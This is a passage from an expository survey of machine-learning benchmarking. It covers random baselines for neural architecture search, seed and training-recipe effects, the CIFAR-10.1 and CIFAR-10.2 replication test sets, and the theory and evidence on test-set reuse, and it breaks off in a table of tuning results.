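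On CIFAR-10 this ranged from −0.48% to 0.74%. CNAS had the highest value but did worse than random on all four other datasets. Yang and colleagues suspect that such results come from tuning hyperparameters on CIFAR-10, which would mean the methods were specialized to that dataset.

Random designs did so well because accuracy varied little across the DARTS search space. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from it. Their average accuracy was 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and even the worst reached 96.18%. The published DARTS result, 97.24%, is less than one standard deviation above that average. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, nearly one random design in five would match or beat it.

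They then replaced the operations with a deliberately poor set, including plain 11×11 convolutions, and the distribution of accuracies shifted by only 0.18 points. Most of the accuracy therefore came from what people had fixed in advance, such as how cells connect and stack. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) likewise notes that random search succeeded in spaces already known to contain good designs.

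### What the training recipe contributed

Yang and colleagues noticed that the random designs of one method often beat those of another by more than any search improved on its own random designs. Since the methods also used different training recipes, they took eight random designs from the DARTS space and trained them under ten recipes. The plainest was 600 epochs of ordinary training. The fullest added:

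- Cutout, which blanks out a 16×16 square, up to a quarter of the picture, in each training image;
- DropPath, which switches off random paths through the network during training;
- an auxiliary tower, an extra classifier attached partway through the network, whose mistakes also count during training;
- AutoAugment, a set of image alterations that another search program had selected;
- 1,500 epochs instead of 600;
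- more filters in each layer.

The fullest training recipe raised accuracy by more than three points over the plainest, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. This comparison slightly understates the effect of architecture, because the full recipe includes extra filters, which Yang and colleagues count as part of the training protocol but which change the network itself. Under the full recipe, the best of the eight random designs reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result Yang and colleagues cite.

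The NASNet results contain a simple example of the same problem. The small NASNet-A had an error of 2.65%, and the best DenseNet had 3.46%, a difference of 81 test images. But only NASNet-A was trained with Cutout. Without it, NASNet-A's error was 3.41%, which reduces the difference to 5 images. That result is still an achievement, since NASNet-A had about an eighth as many weights as DenseNet. Even this comparison is not quite equal, because Zoph and colleagues also trained NASNet-A with a new form of DropPath, which they found improved it significantly.

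Cutout could even reverse a ranking. Without it, Shake-Shake, a hand-designed network about the same size as the large version of NASNet-A, had an error of 2.86%, against 2.97% for NASNet-A. With Cutout, NASNet-A had the lower error, 2.40% against 2.56%. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, but the network ranked first in a results table would depend on which pair of errors the table listed.

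### Seed variation

Training also depends on random numbers, which set the network's starting weights, the order of the training images and the way each image is cropped or flipped. A program generates these random numbers from a single number, the seed.

Yang and colleagues trained each of 32 random designs twice, with different seeds. Accuracy changed by 0.13 percentage points on average and by 0.39 at most. The designs were so close in accuracy that these changes reordered about a quarter of all pairs, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only 0.48.

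If the scores follow a normal distribution, an average change of 0.13 points between two runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.115 points for a single run. The standard deviation among the 214 random designs was 0.23, twice as large. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so by this rough estimate a quarter of the variance among the designs came from the seed, not the architecture.

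Reporting only the best run exaggerates gains further. In Li and Talwalkar's rerun of DARTS, the final network had an average error of 2.78% over ten seeds, but 2.62% with the best one. In 2021, David Picard tried up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10. The average variance was low, but it was easy to find seeds that did much better or worse than the rest, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026). Such outliers are to be expected, because the best of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. At 0.115 points per standard deviation, that would be 0.44 points, which is more than most of the searches gained over random designs.

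Keller Jordan found in a 2023 study that repeated training runs differ noticeably in accuracy on a given test set but very little in accuracy on the distribution the test images came from. A network that does unusually well on one half of the test images has little or no advantage on the other half. Someone who picks the best seed by its test score is therefore mostly selecting for luck on those particular images, which is a small case of adaptive overfitting.

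Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues argued in 2021 that a comparison should account for all such sources of chance, including the choice of training and test images and the search for hyperparameters. Instead of comparing two single scores, they proposed estimating the probability that one method beats the other in a fresh run. With a seed standard deviation of 0.115 points, an architecture that is truly better by 0.1 points would win about 73% of single-run comparisons. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) reports that in one NAS search space, a search with shared weights had only a 61% chance of beating a random search that ran for the same time.

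Short training runs add further noise to the search. The original DARTS procedure picked its final network after 100 epochs of training. When Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS, they compared the winners of four searches after 100 epochs and again after 600, and the network that was best at 100 epochs was the worst at 600.

### Where search did better than chance

Zoph and colleagues compared their controller with random search, giving both the same computing resources. The controller's best design beat random search's best by more than one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its top 25 designs were also better on average. However, the designs had been trained for only 20 epochs, so the gap might not remain after full training.

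Evidence also suggests that the low-compute methods failed because of shared weights, not their search strategies. Yu and colleagues tested three methods in a space of 423,624 small networks whose accuracies were already known. The best of ten searches had a 7% chance of beating the best of ten random picks for ENAS, 24% for DARTS and 62% for NAO. Shared weights ranked the networks very differently from separate training, with an average tau of 0.195. When Yu and colleagues gave ENAS and NAO the known accuracies instead, their chances of beating random selection rose to 90% and 92%. These two strategies worked with accurate scores, but the early searches had needed so much compute because they got such scores by training each candidate separately.

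The most direct defence came from Bender, Liu and colleagues at Google (2020). In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, they object that most of the negative results come from small datasets such as CIFAR-10, and some from heavily restricted search spaces. They ran their own weight-sharing search on ImageNet in three larger spaces, comparing only networks of about the same speed. It reached 76.3% to 76.6% accuracy. The best of 50 random designs reached 75.4% in the smallest space and 74.6% in the other two, and the best of 250 still scored lower than the search in all three. One search took about as much computation as trying 15 to 30 random designs.

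The spread of the random designs helps explain the disagreement. Their accuracies had standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.7 points in these three spaces, compared with 0.23 in the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. A search can gain little where nearly all designs are equally good. The negative results therefore apply to popular search spaces on CIFAR-10 and do not show that architecture is unimportant. For example, the choice between plain and residual networks of 110 layers had changed the error on CIFAR-10 by more than 50 points.

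### What a fair comparison needs

Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, list three reasons published NAS results are hard to compare: the methods search different spaces, train their final networks with different recipes and hold out different validation images. To address this, they trained every design in one small space with a single recipe. An ordinary paper should at least compare its new architecture with rivals trained under the same recipe. Yang and colleagues also recommend reporting scores with and without the usual training tricks.

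A shared training recipe can still favour one architecture if its hyperparameters were tuned for that architecture. Li and Talwalkar trained their random designs with settings that the DARTS team had tuned for its own network, which may have put the random designs at a disadvantage. Each architecture should get the same amount of tuning, and the computation used for tuning should count as part of the search. Yang and colleagues found no report of that computation for any of the methods they examined.

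NAS methods should also be compared with random designs from the same search space. Li and Talwalkar suggest measuring a method's value by how much extra computing random search would need to match it. Such baselines are still used, as in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), which includes a version of its system that draws designs at random.

Finally, each network needs several runs with different seeds. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.115 points, about ten runs of each network are enough to distinguish a 0.1-point difference in their averages from seed variation. In Li and Talwalkar's experiments, one full training run took about 1.5 GPU-days, so comparing two networks would take about 30 GPU-days, six times the reported time for the DARTS search. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 NAS papers from leading conferences and found that none came with everything needed to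 reproduce its results exactly, and that all lacked the random seeds.

Training a network again with different seeds reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the seed. At 97% accuracy, a 10,000-image test set still leaves a sampling margin of about ±0.3 points for a single network, and reducing that margin takes more test images.

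## A new test set for CIFAR-10: lower scores, nearly the same ranking (2018–2019)

Until 2018, researchers ranked CIFAR-10 models on the same 10,000 test images they had used to decide which models to keep. In June of that year, Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar released CIFAR-10.1, a replacement test set of about 2,000 new images, and ran 30 existing models on it. Their 2019 paper covers 34 models and repeats the experiment on ImageNet. Every model scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images, but the ranking barely changed.

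### Collecting the new images

Recht and colleagues wanted the new images to differ from the old ones only by chance, so they took them from the same collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, then still available. To recover the search keyword of each CIFAR-10 image, they found its exact copy in the collection with a nearest-neighbour search, which looks for the stored image with the smallest pixel-by-pixel difference. They used only the 25 most common keywords in each class. Images from rarer keywords could have made the new test set harder by accident, because CIFAR-10 contains few such images for models to train on.

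One of the four then played the role of the students who had originally sorted the images. For each keyword, this author looked through the existing CIFAR-10 images and then picked similar ones from those remaining in the collection, following the original instruction sheet. This produced about 9,000 candidates. A second author acted as the original researchers and removed any image that seemed unclear or broke the rules. This left a few keywords with too few images, so the first author went back for more. Only "alley cat", which supplies less than 0.3% of CIFAR-10, required a search through every remaining image.

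They drew a random sample from the approved candidates, with the same mix of keywords as CIFAR-10. They checked each new image by eye against its ten nearest neighbours, including those in the CIFAR-10 training set, and replaced near-duplicates until none were left. A network that has memorised a training photograph would also correctly classify a slightly altered copy, so near-duplicates would not test it on anything new.

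The researchers ran no classifier on the new images until the set was finished. Otherwise they might have unintentionally favoured images that the models got right or wrong. The models were also independent of the new images, since other people had already published the code for nearly all of them.

The first version had 2,021 images, which gives a sampling margin of about ±1.3 points at 90% accuracy. A larger set would have narrowed the margin, but the researchers feared it would need more doubtful pictures. Ships made up 8% of the images instead of 10%, because many of CIFAR-10's ships came from rare keywords. A second version has exactly 200 images of each class. Weaker models score about 0.3 points higher on it, and the best model's score is the same. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists two versions of CIFAR-10.1, so scores in different papers may be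 based on slightly different sets of images.

### The scores and the ranking

The table shows ten of the 34 models. PyramidNet is a residual network whose layers widen gradually, VGG is a plain convolutional network, and DARC is a residual network trained with an extra penalty against overfitting. The "random features" model uses filters cut at random from images instead of learned ones.

| Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop (points) | Old rank | New rank |
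|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 | 6 | 5 |
| Shake-Shake, same size, no Cutout | 97.0% | 91.4% | 5.6 | 8 | 10 |
| DARC | 96.6% | 89.5% | 7.1 | 12 | 16 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| NASNet | 95.4% | 88.8% | 6.6 | 19 | 18 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
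| VGG, 15 layers | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 27 | 27 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 30 | 30 |
| Random features, 32,000 filters | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 34 | 34 |

No model moved by more than four places. The 34 models form 561 pairs, and 536 of these kept their order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.91. Spearman's rho is 0.98.

These values are so high partly because the models differ so much. The five weakest were four points or more behind all the others on the old test set and had little chance of overtaking them. The models in 7th to 16th place were much closer together, with old scores from 97.1% to 95.9%. The same ten models took places 7 to 16 on the new test set, but 14 of their 45 pairs changed order, and Spearman's rho among them is only 0.61. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since balancing the classes alone moved several models by two or three places. CIFAR-10.1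 therefore confirms differences of several points between models, but provides little evidence about differences of a few tenths of a point.

Some methods helped more on the new images than on the old ones. In the 2018 report, Recht and colleagues point to Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. Adding it to a Shake-Shake network raised accuracy by only 0.12 points on the old test set but by about 1.5 points on the new one. For a Wide ResNet, the gains were about 1 point and 2.2 points. The Shake-Shake gain on the new set is about 30 images, which is probably more than sampling error, because networks tend to fail on the same images. Cutout changes how a network is trained, not its architecture. Making a ResNet wider also helped more on the new images than making it deeper.

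### Predicting the new score from the old one

On a graph of new accuracy against old accuracy, the 34 models lie close to a straight line. With both accuracies in percent, the line is

new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

For the 110-layer ResNet, the linear fit predicts 1.69 × 93.5 − 72.7 = 85.3%, and the measured accuracy was 85.2%. A model that scored one point higher than another on the old images typically scored about 1.7 points higher on the new ones. The 95% confidence interval for this slope is 1.63 to 1.76.

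The line works less well for the best models. It predicts 93.6% for PyramidNet with AutoAugment, which reached 95.5%. Even for a model with a perfect score on the old images, it predicts only 96.3% on the new ones. The 2018 report had a slightly different line, new = 1.62 × old − 65.51, fitted without the five models trained with AutoAugment. All five later did better than that line predicts, four of them by less than a point and PyramidNet by 1.6 points.

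Recht and colleagues found that a curve fits better, and offer a simple model of how it could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each network a skill s, and the network classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy is

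accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ, called the probit, to both sides leaves a linear function of skill. The probits of a network's accuracies on two test sets are then linear functions of each other:

Φ⁻¹(new) = u · Φ⁻¹(old) + v

If the new images are harder on average but their difficulties vary as much as those of the old images, u is 1 and every network loses the same amount on the probit scale. The CIFAR-10 results come close to this. Subtracting 0.47 from the probit of each old accuracy predicts 69.0% for the weakest model in the table (67.9% measured), 85.2% for the 110-layer ResNet (85.2% measured) and 95.3% for the best model (95.5% measured). This calculation uses one constant instead of the straight line's two and, unlike the line, predicts a perfect new score from a perfect old one.

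It also suggests caution about taking the slope of 1.69 as evidence that better models cope better with the change of images. The better models lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, but their errors often grew by a larger factor. Shake-Shake with Cutout made errors 2.4 times as often on the new test set as on the original, and DARC 3.1 times as often, while the factor was only 1.7 for an early convolutional network trained without data augmentation. On the probit scale, strong and weak models lost about the same amount.

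### Overfitted test images or different new ones?

The drop in a network's score combines the adaptivity gap (overfitting to the old test images), the distribution gap (systematic differences between the old and new images) and the generalization gap (Recht and colleagues' term for sampling luck). The 110-layer ResNet's error rose 8.3 points, from 6.5% to 14.8%. The 95% confidence interval for its new accuracy is about ±1.6 points, so most of the drop must come from the adaptivity and distribution gaps, which only a comparison of many networks can separate.

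The best model led the 110-layer ResNet by 4.9 points on the old images and by 10.3 on the new ones. If adaptive overfitting had produced much of the later models' apparent progress, their new scores would have leveled off while their old scores kept rising. The probit scale removes most of the growth in the lead, but even on that scale the later models did not lose more than the earlier ones. All the models scored lower on the new images, which is consistent with a distribution gap.

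Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting from reuse of the test set might still have inflated every model's old score by roughly the same amount. The ranking would then be sound even though all the scores were too high.

One of their experiments makes a large inflation of this kind unlikely, at least for three models. They divided the training images into five parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other four parts and the old test images. The VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0%, compared with 93.6% on the official test set. Wide ResNet scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, compared with 95.7%, and Shake-Shake with Cutout between 97.2% and 97.4%, compared with 97.1%. If years of selection had inflated the official scores by several points, accuracy on these other images from the same source should have been lower. The test is imperfect because researchers had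 often used some of the training images for validation when they designed their models.

### Explanations that failed

Recht and colleagues also checked whether something more ordinary could explain the drop:

- **Near-duplicates.** About 800 of the old test images, or 8%, closely resemble another CIFAR-10 image, usually one the models had trained on, and most models get 99% to 100% of these right. If a model with 93% accuracy gets all of them right, its accuracy x on the rest satisfies 0.93 = 0.92x + 0.08, so x is 92.4%. Near-duplicates therefore explain only about 0.6 points of its drop of 8 or more.
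- **Hyperparameters tuned to the old images.** The researchers tried a grid of learning rates, amounts of dropout and penalties on large weights for a VGG network. The best combination raised its accuracy on the new images only from 85.3% to 85.8%, even though they chose it using those images.
- **Unfamiliar kinds of images.** They added half of the new images to the training set and tested a VGG network on the other half. In two attempts it scored 85.1% and 85.4%, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. But the added images made up only 2% of the training set, so this experiment could have missed a difference that takes many examples to learn.
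- **An obvious difference between the two sets.** They trained residual networks to tell old test images from new ones. The best was right 53.1% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing.
- **Bad images.** They looked at the new images that every model had misclassified, and found that the labels were correct and that people could recognise the objects.

In a more objective check of the images, nine graduate students classified the roughly 5% of each set that was hardest for the models, without knowing which set an image came from. On average, they scored 0.8 points higher on the new images. This is weak evidence that the two sets are equally hard for people, because the check used only 115 new images and only the hardest part of each set.

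### Slightly harder images

Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are probably a little harder for the models, because the people who selected them judged slightly differently from the original students. They did not measure this directly for CIFAR-10. Their best evidence comes from ImageNet, where they collected 10,000 new images and found a similar pattern. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the old images to 72.2% on the new ones, and the fitted line was new = 1.11 × old − 20.2.

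For ImageNet, at least ten paid online workers judged whether each candidate image showed the intended object. The share who said yes is the image's selection frequency. The researchers made three test sets from the same candidates and removed incorrect images from each:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
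| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequencies in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Accuracy therefore varied by 14 points depending on how clear an example of its class an image had to be, even though all the images had passed a label check. That is about as large as the difference between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet (2012) and a few networks designed to match it.

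This shows that small changes in selection can cause large drops, but not that they did so on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues did not measure selection frequencies for the old and new CIFAR-10 images. They suggest that small objects, unusual poses and photographic filters might make an image hard, but did not test this. The original students had already chosen images from the collection, so the remaining ones may have been worse on average. The researchers kept the new set small to limit this effect, but could not rule it out.

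In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the ImageNet version of the experiment. With only about ten workers per image, selection frequencies are noisy. The new candidates were also worse on average than the original images, which had already passed ImageNet's selection. When a new image and an original image had the same high measured frequency, the new image's was therefore more likely to be inflated by chance, and its true frequency was probably lower. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as coins that can only land heads, but they are still fair and would probably land tails at least once in the next ten flips.

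Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original ImageNet images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had found a slightly higher frequency for the new images. After correcting for this difference, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points. The slope of the line fell from 1.13 to 1.01.

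The correction strengthens the case that harder images caused most of the ImageNet drop. It weakens the claim that progress on the old images brought even greater progress on the new ones, since a slope of 1.01 means the two were roughly equal. The corrected results still show no sign of the levelling off that adaptive overfitting would cause.

CIFAR-10.1 could have a related flaw, though not exactly the same one, because nobody matched its images by measured selection frequency. A person's decision to accept an image is also a noisy measurement, and if the leftover images were worse on average, more borderline cases would have passed the same check. Engstrom and colleagues studied only ImageNet, so their estimate does not show how much of the CIFAR-10 drop this could explain.

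### CIFAR-10.2 and the effect of training

A second replacement set, CIFAR-10.2, followed in 2020. In *CIFAR 10.2*, Lu, Nott and colleagues describe it as 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images, again from 80 Million Tiny Images. They made it for *Harder or Different?*, a paper whose title refers to two possibilities. New images may be harder for any model, or they may differ from CIFAR-10 in ways that hurt only models trained on CIFAR-10.

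In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested 1,060 models on both replacement sets. The models included neural networks and much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images. On the probit scale, a straight line explained 99.5% of the variance in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and 99.7% on CIFAR-10.2. Changing a model's hyperparameters, stopping its training early or giving it fewer training images moved it along the line.

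This is further evidence against adaptive overfitting. Nobody had selected a half-trained network, or one trained on 1% of the images, for its high test score. If selection had inflated the famous architectures' scores, those architectures should have fallen below the line that such models form. But the models in this study cover an even wider range of accuracy than the original 34, so the close fit does not show that the new sets preserve the order of models whose accuracies differ by a few tenths of a point.

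Miller and colleagues then tested networks trained on ImageNet but never on CIFAR-10, so nothing in their training favoured the original images over the new ones. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and restricted the networks' answers to the ImageNet classes that correspond to CIFAR-10's ten. The networks still did worse on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, but the drop was smaller than for CIFAR-10-trained models of similar accuracy. When Miller and colleagues continued training ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10, the results returned to the trend line for CIFAR-10-trained models.

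Both explanations therefore seem partly right. The new images are harder for current models in general, and training on CIFAR-10 also teaches a model patterns that are less reliable on new images, even ones from the same collection. Some of the extra difficulty may come from errors in the new set. *Deephys* (2023) reports accuracy about 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2 and attributes this to many mislabelled and difficult images. It gives examples but does not count the wrong labels, so how much of the drop they explain is unclear.

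## Why years of test-set reuse changed rankings so little (2015–2026)

Models ranked in nearly the same order on CIFAR-10.1 as on the original test set, even though researchers had spent nine years choosing models by their scores on the original images. Results of this kind are the central puzzle of *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a 2026 book by Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Statisticians traditionally kept test sets under strict control, but machine-learning researchers shared theirs freely, and benchmarks still worked. Hardt also co-wrote most of the research that tries to explain why, so the explanations come largely from one group of authors.

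Reusing a test set breaks the rule that test images must not influence the choice of model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) notes that the score can still be informative, but that its margin of error may become much wider.

### What theory guarantees

Suppose researchers settle on k models before they score any of them on n test images. For a single model, the probability that the test accuracy is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that at least one of the k models is off by that much is at most k times as large. This step is the union bound. Setting the total equal to δ, the risk one is willing to take, and solving for ε gives

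ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

For 1,000 models, 10,000 images and a 5% risk, the margin ε is 2.3 percentage points. The number of models has little effect because it enters the formula through a logarithm. For one model ε is 1.4 points, and for a million it is 3.0 points. The formula also allows for the worst case, an accuracy near 50%, where scores vary most. For 1,000 models with about 95% accuracy, a normal approximation reduces the margin to about 0.9 points.

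The calculation no longer holds when earlier scores influence later models. In that case, k must be replaced by the number of models that researchers might have built in response to any possible scores. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) count these in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. A test set of n images can produce n + 1 different scores, so after k − 1 scores there are up to (n + 1)^(k − 1) candidates for the next model. With that number in the formula, the margin is 6.6 points after ten rounds and 68 points after 1,000, and the latter is too wide to be useful.

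### Overfitting a leaderboard on purpose

A weak guarantee does not show that overfitting will happen. But Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an easy way to produce it on a task with two classes:

1. Submit k lists of random labels for the test images.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. Give each image the label that most of the kept lists give it, and submit the result.

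Each kept list agrees with the true labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n). With 1,000 lists and 10,000 images, the score is about 57% by a normal approximation, even though the lists came from coin flips and the method has learned nothing about new images.

An ordinary-looking analysis can go wrong in the same way. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set.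 It scored over 63% on the test set. That test set was as large as CIFAR-10's, and the analyst had used it only to confirm which attributes to keep.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout", a test set that researchers can question only through a program. Their program, Thresholdout, handles each model as follows:

1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the test set.
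2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which it varies slightly at random, it reports the training accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the test accuracy with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Thresholdout, a method for reusing a test set, reports a model's training accuracy when it is close to the test accuracy, and otherwise reports the test accuracy with noise added. Researchers whose models do not overfit the training data therefore learn almost nothing about the test set. The noise hides the influence of any single example, a technique from differential privacy, which was developed to protect personal records. The number of models Thresholdout can safely evaluate grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as few of them overfit the training data. In an experiment with random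 labels, it prevented nearly all overfitting to the test set.

Thresholdout would work poorly on CIFAR-10 because networks usually classify all the training images correctly. With the experiment's four-point threshold, every evaluation of a network with 94% test accuracy would use up part of the budget, while a network with 97% would usually get back its training score of 100%.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where only the best score matters. The algorithm stores the best score so far. If a new model beats it by a set margin, the algorithm releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. A contestant whose model gets a few more images right by luck therefore sees no change. With a margin of one percentage point, the best score can rise only about 100 times, so the union bound has to cover far fewer possible sequences of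 released scores.

However contestants choose their models, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness and improved the dependence on n to 1/n^0.4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the bound for 10,000 images from 4.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Both worst-case bounds are much too loose to separate leading CIFAR-10 models.

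A practical version of the Ladder sets its margin to one standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality through this version, and the order of the top ten changed only slightly. They also tested whether the first-place submission was better than each of the next nine and, after correcting for the number of tests, found a significant difference only for those in eighth and ninth place.

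CIFAR-10 has had neither kind of protection, since anyone can download its test labels. But Blum and Hardt point out that people in effect follow the Ladder's rule if they use a test set only to check whether a new model is well above the previous best. This was partly true of CIFAR-10. Researchers built on large improvements such as residual connections, but they also published gains of only a dozen test images, which the Ladder would probably have withheld.

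### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that different models tend to make mistakes on the same images. They define the similarity of two models as the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, the average similarity was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if the models made their mistakes independently.

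Twenty random networks from a run of DARTS, an architecture search method that blends candidate operations, had an average accuracy of 96.8% on CIFAR-10. If their mistakes were independent, two networks would both be right or both be wrong on 93.8% of the images (0.968² + 0.032²), but the measured average was 97.5%. In a typical pair, one network was therefore right and the other wrong on about 250 of the 10,000 test images, instead of 620.

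That lowers the standard error of the difference between their scores from about 25 images to about 16. If one model's test score is roughly correct, a similar model's score probably is too. A thousand similar models therefore offer far fewer chances of a lucky score than a thousand unrelated ones.

Mania and colleagues used this to derive a sharper union bound. For the 20 random DARTS networks, it lets researchers test about ten times as many models with the same guarantee, and for the 20 that the search rated highest, twelve times as many. The factor rises above 10,000 on the further assumption that every model gets certain easy images right and that the models' mistakes on the rest are independent. Real models also share mistakes on hard images, so Mania and colleagues expect the true figure to be even higher.

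These multiples apply to models chosen in advance. When earlier scores guide the choice, the argument works only if every model the researchers might have built resembles one of a fairly small set. That is plausible for CIFAR-10, where most leading networks descend from a few designs, but Mania and colleagues did not test it on the benchmark's history. Their result also gives stronger support to large differences than to small ones. Even between two very similar networks, a standard error of 16 images is 0.16 points, so a lead of 0.1 points could easily be luck.

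### Ten possible labels

The attack with random labels works best with two classes, because a wrong guess then reveals the right answer. With ten classes, a wrong guess leaves nine possibilities. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that with m classes and few enough scores, the inflation can grow no faster than

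√(k · ln(n) / (n · m))

The number of test-set scores needed to inflate accuracy by a given amount therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, m. By this bound, ten classes require at least five times as many scores as two.

The proof assumes someone who starts with no knowledge of the labels, but a real researcher already has a good model. Feldman and colleagues tried attacks on ImageNet that used such a model's predictions. The most effective attacks considered only the classes the model rated most likely for each image, as few as two. The best one inflated accuracy by about 3 points after 5,000 scores. They suggest counting only the images that are hard to classify and the labels that are plausible for them.

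By that count, CIFAR-10 has less protection than its ten classes suggest, since for many hard images the choice may be between only two labels, such as cat and dog. But there is also less to gain, because a network with 95% accuracy gets only 500 test images wrong. The number of classes probably explains more about ImageNet, which has 1,000, than about CIFAR-10. Feldman and colleagues also note that effective attacks take some sophistication, so a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to make one by accident.

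### What happened in 120 competitions

The theory explains why overfitting might be mild, but not how much occurs in practice. CIFAR-10.1 could not measure this directly, because its new images may also have been harder. Kaggle competitions avoid this problem by dividing each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for both without knowing which examples are in which, and they see only their public scores until the competition ends. Because both parts come from the same source, a public score well above the private one suggests adaptive overfitting.

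Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They focused on the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In 33 of these, private accuracy rose with public accuracy and was close to it. In the other, the organisers confirmed that the public and private test data were not a proper random split.

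Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top tenth of submissions by public score. In this group, two more competitions showed a large gap between public and private scores. One had a public test set of only 90 examples, and the other had brain recordings from seven people. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions, the top tenth's public scores were about one point higher than their private scores. In a speech-recognition competition of similar size, the private scores were higher.

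Roelofs and colleagues did find traces of adaptation. They calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as the observed ones. In most of the four largest competitions, large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as adaptive overfitting would produce. The test is not conclusive, because it treats submissions as independent although many teams use similar models. It also flags tiny differences when the test set is very large.

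Any overfitting among the top Kaggle submissions typically added less than one point of accuracy. That is reassuring for most competitions, but leading CIFAR-10 models often differ by much less than a point. Kaggle contestants also did not have the test labels, which CIFAR-10 researchers have had since 2009.

### Tuning 7,200 networks on test images

Nobody knows how often CIFAR-10 researchers consulted the test set. In October 2026, Fregonara and colleagues reported a test of whether models keep their ranking when all of them are deliberately tuned on test images. They had found this practice in widely used code. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, checks the network after every epoch on the images used for the final score and keeps the best version. Earlier studies had mostly compared a model tuned on test images with models tuned on validation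 images.

They took eight architectures from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and repeated the following procedure 30 times for each:

1. Pool all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and draw 60,000 of them at random for training, allowing repeats. This leaves out about 37% of the images. Half of those become the validation set and half the test set, about 11,040 images each.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), momentum (how far earlier corrections carry over into the next), training length and random seed.
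3. Train a network with each combination, and measure its accuracy on both sets.
4. Select the network with the best validation accuracy and the one with the best test accuracy, and compare their test accuracies.

Eight architectures, each trained with 30 combinations in each of 30 runs, make 7,200 networks. Both selection rules choose from the same 30 networks, so their results differ only because of the set used for selection. The difference cannot be negative, since the second rule picks the highest test score. The table gives averages over the 30 runs. The last column gives the standard deviation of the validation-tuned score across runs, which reflects changes in images, settings and seeds.

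| Architecture | Tuned on validation images | Tuned on test images | Gain (points) | Run-to-run spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake | 95.36% | 95.47% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
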